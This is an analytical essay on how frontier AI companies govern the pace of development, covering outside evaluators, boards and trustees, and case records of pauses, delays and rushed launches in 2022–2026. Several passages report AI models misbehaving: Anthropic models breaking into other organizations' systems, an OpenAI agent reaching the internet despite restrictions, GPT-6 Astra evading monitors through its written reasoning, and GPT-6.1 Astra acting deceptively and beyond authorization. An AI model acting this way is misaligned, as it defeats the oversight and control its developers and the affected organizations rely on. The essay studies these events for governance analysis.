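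An embedded evaluator looks for problems all the time, rather than leaving one employee to decide alone whether to report them, often after something has gone wrong. In the first such arrangement, a small one, Anthropic gave the evaluator METR eight weeks in September 2026 to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organizations' systems. The company left open continuing the work for as long as METR thought necessary, according to *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile commentary in The Blaze.

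METR says it takes no money from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models for testing. But the writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR depends on the philanthropy of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who put a large Anthropic stake into his foundation. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the claim without vouching for it. The stake could have been worth more than $7 billion in May. Moskovitz says all his Anthropic shares are in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit.

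This connection is indirect, and it isn't evidence that METR softened any finding. METR has since questioned the methods in one of Anthropic's risk reports while agreeing that the risk was low. But a company's rivals and critics won't trust a favorable report from an evaluator whose donors gain when the company's shares rise, even if the report is right. This objection would largely disappear if every frontier company had to pay into a fund for evaluations and a government agency chose the evaluators.

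The more basic limit is that evaluators can only report what they find, and somebody else has to act on it. If an evaluator finds that a company has trained a model too early, she can tell the company's leaders, and perhaps the public or a regulator, depending on what she has agreed to keep secret. Her report would be most useful at OpenAI, where the safety committee can halt a release, or at Anthropic if the trustees received it directly. At Meta or SpaceX, it would go to a board whose members Zuckerberg or Musk can replace.

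American regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks and can demand changes. A bank can't send the examiners away when they become inconvenient, but an AI company that invites its own evaluators can later decide not to invite them back, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

### Whether insulation makes leaders answer to the public

Shielding an AI company's leaders from shareholders makes the company more careful only if the leaders are more cautious than the shareholders. Even then, the leaders are no more answerable to the public, which still can't appoint, pay or dismiss them.

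Fried and Reiter describe trustees and nonprofit directors who can override investors as "agents without principals", because they are supposed to represent society but answer only to themselves. Fried and Reiter worry more that these unaccountable guardians will do too much, and defeat their own purpose, than that they will do too little. They agree that the second problem, which is the usual criticism, can happen. Investors who hand over money in stages can press guardians to care less about safety, and staff paid in shares may do the same.

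Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to an independent board that could protect the brand's social mission and choose its own successors. For about 20 years, the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board announced that it wouldn't renew the license of the company selling its ice cream in Israel. The decision harmed Unilever's investors, as several American states sold their Unilever securities and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. It also led Unilever, the next year, to give the Israeli company a permanent right to make the sales the board had wanted to stop.

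Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023. They conclude that investors should be wary of any such guardians they cannot remove, and they doubt that many companies will choose the arrangement again. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

Two failures are limited evidence, particularly as these are the only two companies where such guardians had full protection from investors. The Ben & Jerry's board worked for two decades before it failed. Its members also took on a political cause that many customers and state governments opposed, whereas most Americans would like AI companies to be more careful. But the cases show why formal power can be hard to use. A board that dismisses a chief executive or halts a product still needs people to run the company, and they may refuse or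 leave. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors after Altman's return that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. That was less welcome news for anyone hoping that the trust could stop Amodei in an emergency.

Research on other companies gives some reason to distrust insulating leaders from shareholders. *Misalignment Under the Radar*, a paper for investors, cites findings that companies with both extra-vote shares and staggered boards did worse than the stock market, and that large investors put less money into companies with extra-vote shares. This suggests that protected insiders often use their freedom to benefit themselves. The findings don't show how insiders treat the public, since a company that spent heavily on safety could also disappoint its shareholders.

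The chain of appointments at Meta and SpaceX leads almost immediately back to Zuckerberg and Musk, and at Alphabet it leads to Page and Brin. At Anthropic it leads to trustees who choose their own successors and seven founders who need no one else's approval. OpenAI's chain leads to the Foundation's directors, who also choose their successors but are monitored by two elected attorneys general. This insulation has left most of these leaders answerable to themselves or a small group of colleagues. Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee are still better than nothing, because they give people without a founder's fortune a chance to object, and the committee can enforce its objections. But their effect is limited while other companies have no equivalent because, as Fried and Reiter note, rivals without such safeguards will quickly take up whatever a company with them gives up.

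Legislators could give outsiders a vote on company boards. German law already requires large companies to give employee representatives, whether or not they own shares, half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers. A similar law for frontier AI companies could reserve seats for directors whom a public body appoints and can remove. Those directors might vote for a faster pace than the polls favor once they had seen the evidence, but the public body could then replace them.

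## Case records of decisions to speed up, hold back or pause

No frontier company yet has directors whom the public can replace. We can judge the existing governance arrangements by looking at decisions companies have already made and asking what prompted each one, who made it, whether a governing body acted, what the company gave up, and whether anyone outside could check the company's account.

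### OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with them. The four were OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, AI policy researcher Helen Toner and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They had the legal power to dismiss him, and OpenAI's investors had no vote. The three directors from outside the company held no shares in it.

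Altman was back within five days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to him and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and Sutskever, who regretted his vote, signed it too. Many employees also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which no investor would have accepted if the staff had left. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

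It's hard to tell how much the share sale influenced the staff, because they had also heard almost no explanation for the dismissal, and many liked Altman. If money were the main reason, employees with a lot of shares to sell should have signed the letter more often than recent hires with few. Nobody has published that comparison, but since nine in ten employees signed, most of the recent hires must have signed too.

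The evidence that Altman's dismissal was a fight between caution and speed is weak, though people often remember it that way. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Toner said later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Both accounts can be true, because directors need accurate information from the chief executive to oversee safety.

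Testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also suggests that Altman's removal was about trust. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In a 52-page memo for the outside directors, he had accused Altman of lying and setting executives against one another. He also testified that, after the dismissal, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI.

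The case is therefore weak evidence about whether Altman wanted to go faster than his directors did. It is much stronger evidence that the legal power to dismiss a leader isn't enough when the staff and the main investor can take the business elsewhere.

### Anthropic's holds on Claude and Mythos

A month before the dismissal, Toner had annoyed Altman by co-writing a paper that praised Anthropic for holding back its first model, Claude. Anthropic finished training a version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it. Its leaders said they wanted more time for safety testing and feared starting a dangerous race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic followed with Claude in March 2023.

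The paper treated the hold as a costly signal, an action that shows sincerity because an insincere company wouldn't make the same sacrifice. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first with a popular chatbot, but nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how popular chatbots would be, so its leaders may have thought they were giving up much less. The Long-Term Benefit Trust didn't exist yet, and outsiders have only the company's account of its reasons. The hold also didn't prevent the race, which OpenAI started a few months later.

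Anthropic held back Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity work, from February to June 2026. In June it released a safer version that its head of product management called "deliberately more conservative", as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

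*Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (Bau, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's four-month delay with Mythos to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back the full version of GPT-2, a language model it considered too dangerous to release. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless and OpenAI gave up nothing by waiting, so the decision looked to Bau like theater. By 2026, Anthropic had paying customers and close rivals, which made four months a long time to wait.

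Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause on its own in February. Its rules therefore bound it less just as it began one of its most expensive acts of restraint. That fits the view that its leaders wanted to keep the choice for themselves, and it makes the next decision harder to predict from the rules. The hold applied to customers, so it may not have slowed Anthropic's own research.

### The withdrawal that Anthropic didn't choose

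On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, the rules on what American companies may provide to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

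The order kept the models off the market for 19 days, longer than either of the pauses OpenAI announced later that year. It shows that a government can stop a frontier company quickly, without a new law or the agreement of the company's board. But it did not clearly give the public more control. An executive order that month had called for voluntary testing and disclaimed any licensing requirement, and by November the administration was still refusing to release information on how its testing framework worked. Without that information, voters have trouble judging whether officials apply the rules for safety, for foreign policy or to favor one company.

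The order also makes later restraint harder to interpret. When OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. OpenAI might have waited anyway, but a company that has seen the government take a rival's products off the market has a reason to slow down before anyone orders it to. Mowshowitz notes, writing about Anthropic, that outside pressure sometimes forces a company's decision in ways that aren't obvious to outsiders.

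### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down in the summer of 2026. One was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI also could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. It announced this on August 7 and slowed Astra's development, as the framework required.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. Smaller training runs and product work continued.

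This is the best example so far of a safety framework affecting development as well as release. The company had written the rule years earlier, a test result triggered it, and some work stopped. But the break-in alone might have led to a pause. OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, so the new version may not include the rule triggered in August.

Outside experts estimated that the computing used to investigate the break-in cost $4 million to $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Even the higher figure is only about 0.01% of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March. The new monitoring is a larger and lasting cost, since OpenAI estimated that it would use about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI also reported delays to its research but didn't say how long they were.

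In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't attribute the decision to its board or to the Foundation's safety committee. It does describe one useful change in who decides. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Executives who want to continue would then have to restart an activity their staff had already stopped, which is harder than letting it run.

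On September 20, an AI agent in training reached the public internet despite OpenAI's restrictions. The company stopped that run for good, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system again, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The pause ended on October 1, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI had written down in advance why it thought the training was safe, including the assumption that the model couldn't reach the live internet. When that assumption failed, the company had a clear reason to stop, regardless of anyone's mood or the release schedule.

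#### Anthropic's quieter pauses

On August 14, a few days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted the role reversal, since Anthropic usually sounds more cautious than OpenAI.

On September 1, Anthropic disclosed that after its models took unauthorized actions in tests, it had stopped some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some product teams had stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Those teams had to meet set security criteria before returning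 to their old jobs.

The incidents came to light in late July, so these pauses probably overlapped with the August 14 statement. The statement may still have been true, because it concerned a general pause on the strongest models, not a halt to particular kinds of training. But anyone comparing the two companies in mid-August would have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down and Anthropic wasn't.

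Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, welcomed both companies' pauses but said "ad hoc decisions to slow down" weren't enough (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). He wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify. The companies' announcements support his point, because each company acted after something had gone wrong and chose when to tell the public.

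### Releasing Astra and canceling its successor

OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after slowing its development. The delay seems to have worked in some ways. OpenAI reported stronger protections against misuse, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra's behavior drew about half as many serious warnings as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

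But Astra was also harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model had more control over its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of trouble, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI told reporters that this decline was serious but released the model anyway. A leader could defend that choice because Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall, though a more cautious leader might have held it back until monitoring improved.

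Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If each of the three companies made an announcement once every six weeks, at random, the chance that all three would choose the same week as OpenAI would be 1 in 216. That suggests they weren't acting independently, but it doesn't prove that they were racing. Companies may all want to launch after the summer holidays, and people notice the weeks when launches coincide more than the weeks when they don't.

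On September 28, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had gone beyond what users had authorized it to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Canceling a finished model is a stronger step than delaying one, because the company gives up the sales it had planned. In this case the loss was probably small, because OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, a day later, on September 29. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*, described its performance as "Astra-like". The September pause on OpenAI's most capable models was still in force, but customers could not have told from the new release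 that much of the company's frontier research had stopped.

#### The postponed share listing

Selling shares to the public can change the pressure on the people who make escalation decisions, though it isn't one itself. On September 12, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026. He called the year an "ill-advised moment" and gave safety and alignment work as a reason (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

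Earlier statements make safety look like a smaller part of the explanation. The New York Times reported in June that OpenAI was considering a delay until 2027, at a time when SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply, according to Business Today's *2026 public debut*. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, though she left open an earlier date if business went well. She also said the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). So when Altman gave his reason, OpenAI already had a commercial case for waiting and no urgent need for cash.

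Altman also said in the interview that it would be unacceptable to take "like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade", and that he didn't want anyone to take a risk anywhere close to that. This is one of the few times a leader has publicly set an upper limit on the risk he would accept. We can't tell from this whether he would accept 5% or 0.1%, and most of the possible disagreement with the public lies in that range.

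### Anthropic's steps in November 2026

Most of the earlier pauses followed an incident or a bad test result. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. He also announced that Anthropic would hold back general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, and that staff would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable.

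Amodei presented the decisions as Anthropic's own. There is no public record that the trustees or the board's safety committee asked for them, though they may have done so privately.

#### How much time the delay buys

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. That is about 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

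The estimated time gained is much shorter than the delay partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so its researchers can improve their methods and start the run in January with a better plan. Other companies may also reach the same dangerous capabilities first, in which case Anthropic's date barely matters. The exact figure deserves little confidence because it comes from a model of an unprecedented situation, but it seems hard to avoid the conclusion that a delay at one stage in one company gains much less time than the length of the delay.

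Six weeks is also short relative to Anthropic's overall pace. METR, which worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29, found that Anthropic's AI was improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a company doubled its pace and then stopped all work for six weeks of the year, it would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92. People who thought AI was developing too fast a year ago would still see it developing much faster than it was then.

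The 14-day rule would probably delay capability research by less than two weeks. Suppose a new model makes this research 50% faster. In 14 days without it, researchers do 14 days of old-speed work instead of 21. With the new model, they can make up the missing 7 days of work in less than 5 days. If new models become much better at research, the delay will grow, which makes sense for a rule meant to slow AI's contribution to its own development.

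#### What outsiders can check

The blog Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic could verify the delay, because outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day when training starts. It argues that they can't verify the 14-day rule either, because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt. The blog concedes that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the company also disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

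Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. The hold on general releases will start to cost the company money only when it has another model ready to sell.

METR's visit to Anthropic shows the progress and limits of outside checks. Four METR researchers worked there for 11 weeks and published a conclusion that was unflattering to Anthropic, which was calling for a slowdown. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying that it could help competitors speed up their own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That reason is plausible, and even a supporter of slower development might accept it, because publishing methods for faster research would speed everyone up. Still, the redaction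 means that readers have to rely on the judgment of the four people who saw the data.

Rivals didn't visibly slow their releases when Anthropic or OpenAI did. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began. A leader who says that rivals would carry on if her company waited can cite both examples, although a company might slow its training and still release a finished model on schedule.

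### Decisions to hurry

Companies announce their delays, but evidence that they rushed comes mostly from leaks, missed deadlines and occasional candid remarks. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model, Altman called the competition invigorating and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". His statement is unusually direct evidence that a rival's launch changed a release date.

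Google had reacted to ChatGPT in a similar way. In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that members of Google's responsible-AI staff had judged its chatbot, Bard, unready because it could cause harm, and that their manager had overruled them. The manager replied that she had passed the risks on to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch. In both accounts, more senior people went ahead although the staff closest to the testing wanted to wait.

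In May 2024, OpenAI announced its GPT-4o model one day before Google's annual conference. The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A year later, the Financial Times reported that testers sometimes had only days to examine a new model, when they had once had months. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient, which may be true but wouldn't explain why outside testers wanted more time.

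GPT-4o turned out not to be catastrophically dangerous, so the short tests did no catastrophic harm. That does little to justify them, because a good outcome is weak evidence of care when disasters are rare, and each success makes the next week of testing look less necessary.

#### Promises that companies missed

OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received anything close to that. By then its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and Leike had said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

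Two other companies were late with safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing that release as experimental, and published the safety information about three weeks later. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, and it published both documents in August. When the evidence comes out after a release, outsiders can't use it to object beforehand, though a late report doesn't prove that the testing was poor.

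In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its safety levels, including the warning signs to test for, before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without the detailed definition it had promised. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson, when asked about this, said the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for the fourth level.

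Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, offers a general defense of such revisions. Knowledge of AI risk is immature, and rigorous standards could take decades to develop, so companies should publish rough rules early and improve them, much as they do with software. Critics should then ask how often a company revises its rules and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.)

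This argument is persuasive for rules that turn out to be badly designed. It is less persuasive when a company drops a promise shortly before keeping it would have hurt the company, because a revision made to avoid a delay can look the same as one made to fix a mistake. One way to tell them apart is to count how many revisions make the rules stricter and how many make them looser. Honest corrections should do each about equally often, unless the first version was unusually strict.

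The forum post *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* points out that Amodei co-led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and that several future founders of Anthropic worked on these models. The models' success persuaded much of the industry that larger models would keep getting better. The founders may have changed their minds since, or may always have believed that careful people should be at the frontier of AI development. But a fair record of their caution has to include the earlier decisions that helped create the race.

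### Staff who quit and staff who stay

OpenAI's employees brought back a chief executive in 2023 by threatening to leave, and in 2026 some of them did leave because they thought their companies were being reckless. By mid-August, OpenAI had lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior people who had led safety or alignment work. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without the August pause. If he is right, staff can influence the pace of development without formal power, because a frontier company's best researchers are harder to replace than most of its other resources.

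The most widely noticed departure was that of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). His post reached people who rarely follow AI, and the singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers were among those who discussed it online, as ChinaTalk noted. Soon afterwards, Amodei published his first essay on slowing down and Altman ruled out a 2026 share listing. Coxon may have pushed them to speak sooner, but both companies had already been discussing the pace of development for weeks, and Amodei gave other reasons.

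By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. Robinson's criticism deserves some weight because much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's testing comes from those reports. It would deserve more if he named specific decisions that others could investigate.

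On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). If the most worried employees follow his advice, those who remain will on average be less worried, and a chief executive who wants to skip a test will face fewer objections. But a respected safety researcher who stays helps the company recruit, and her presence reassures the public whether or not anyone listens to her. Which choice does more harm depends on whether she can stop anything, so a researcher who can halt a training run after an unresolved alert has a better reason to stay than one who writes reports that executives can ignore.

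Paul Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and on its safety committee, which can halt a release. In lectures in November 2026, he argued that companies should probably slow down now, and estimated a roughly 50% chance of an AI takeover if they built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He spoke for himself and not for the Foundation, according to the introduction to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). The committee therefore includes someone much more worried than most people in the industry, but outsiders can't see how he votes or how often the other members agree with him.

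### Comparing the cases

The table lists the main decisions. "None known" means that the public record doesn't credit a board, trust or committee with the decision.

| Decision | Prompt | Who decided | Governing body that acted | Known cost | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude held back, 2022 | Fear of starting a race | Anthropic's leaders | None known | Chance to beat ChatGPT | None |
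| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Directors' loss of trust | Four directors | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Three directors' seats | Court testimony; summary of a review |
| Short GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Launch date | OpenAI's leaders | None known | Less time to find dangers | Press leaks |
| Mythos held back, February to June 2026 | Dangerous cyber abilities | Anthropic's leaders | None known | Much of a several-month lead | Little beyond release dates |
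| Two Anthropic models withdrawn, June 2026 | Government order | Commerce Department | US government | 19 days off the market | Public could see the withdrawal |
| Anthropic's summer pauses, 2026 | Incidents in tests | Anthropic's leaders | None known | Weeks of some training; new features | METR review of the incidents |
| OpenAI's August pause, 2026 | Break-in; Astra's test results | OpenAI's leaders | None known | Two weeks of some training; more monitoring | Outside reviews of the break-in |
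| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | Agent reached the internet | OpenAI's leaders | None known | One abandoned run; 11 days | OpenAI's own report |
| GPT-6.1 Astra canceled, September 2026 | Poor alignment results | OpenAI's leaders | None known | Planned October release | None of the tests themselves |
| Share listing postponed, September 2026 | Safety; markets; ample cash | OpenAI's leaders | None known | Later access to public investors | Earlier statements to staff |
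| Pretraining delayed, November 2026 | Security and alignment | Anthropic's leaders | None known | At least six weeks | Legal liability for the prospectus |

Managers made nearly all the cautious decisions, as well as the hasty one. The only board in the table that overruled a chief executive lost within a week. Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee twice requested a delay. The table leaves out this exception because he didn't connect the requests to any of the decisions listed. Boards and trustees may also influence leaders privately, and a leader who expects a committee to object may wait without being asked.

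The cautious decisions have mostly been short or done little harm to the company's business, though the hold on Mythos is the clearest exception. Several of the decisions followed an embarrassing incident, when customers and regulators were watching and going ahead would also have hurt the company. We would expect roughly this pattern from leaders who care about safety and face strong competition, but also from leaders who care mainly about their reputations.

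Companies choose which decisions to publicize, so we can't use the list to work out how often they are cautious. If a company considered waiting 20 times in a year, waited twice and announced both delays, the public would hear about those two decisions. It would learn about the 18 decisions to go ahead only if someone leaked them or something went wrong. Leaks are biased the other way, because employees rarely tell journalists that their company decided to wait. Combining announcements and leaks doesn't cancel out the biases, because nobody knows how large either one is.

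It would help if companies registered their planned decisions with an outside body, in confidence, much as researchers pre-register experiments. Each company could state when it intended to start its next large training run, which tests it would complete first and when it hoped to release the model. That would make it easy to check whether a company had waited six weeks, as it claimed, or had skipped a week of testing.

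Even a complete register wouldn't show what another leader would have done with the same model, rivals and investors. In November 2023, after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. This nearly provided such a comparison, because Shear had written two months earlier that if AI development was then moving at a speed of 10, it should slow to a 1 or a 2, but he held the job for only about three days.
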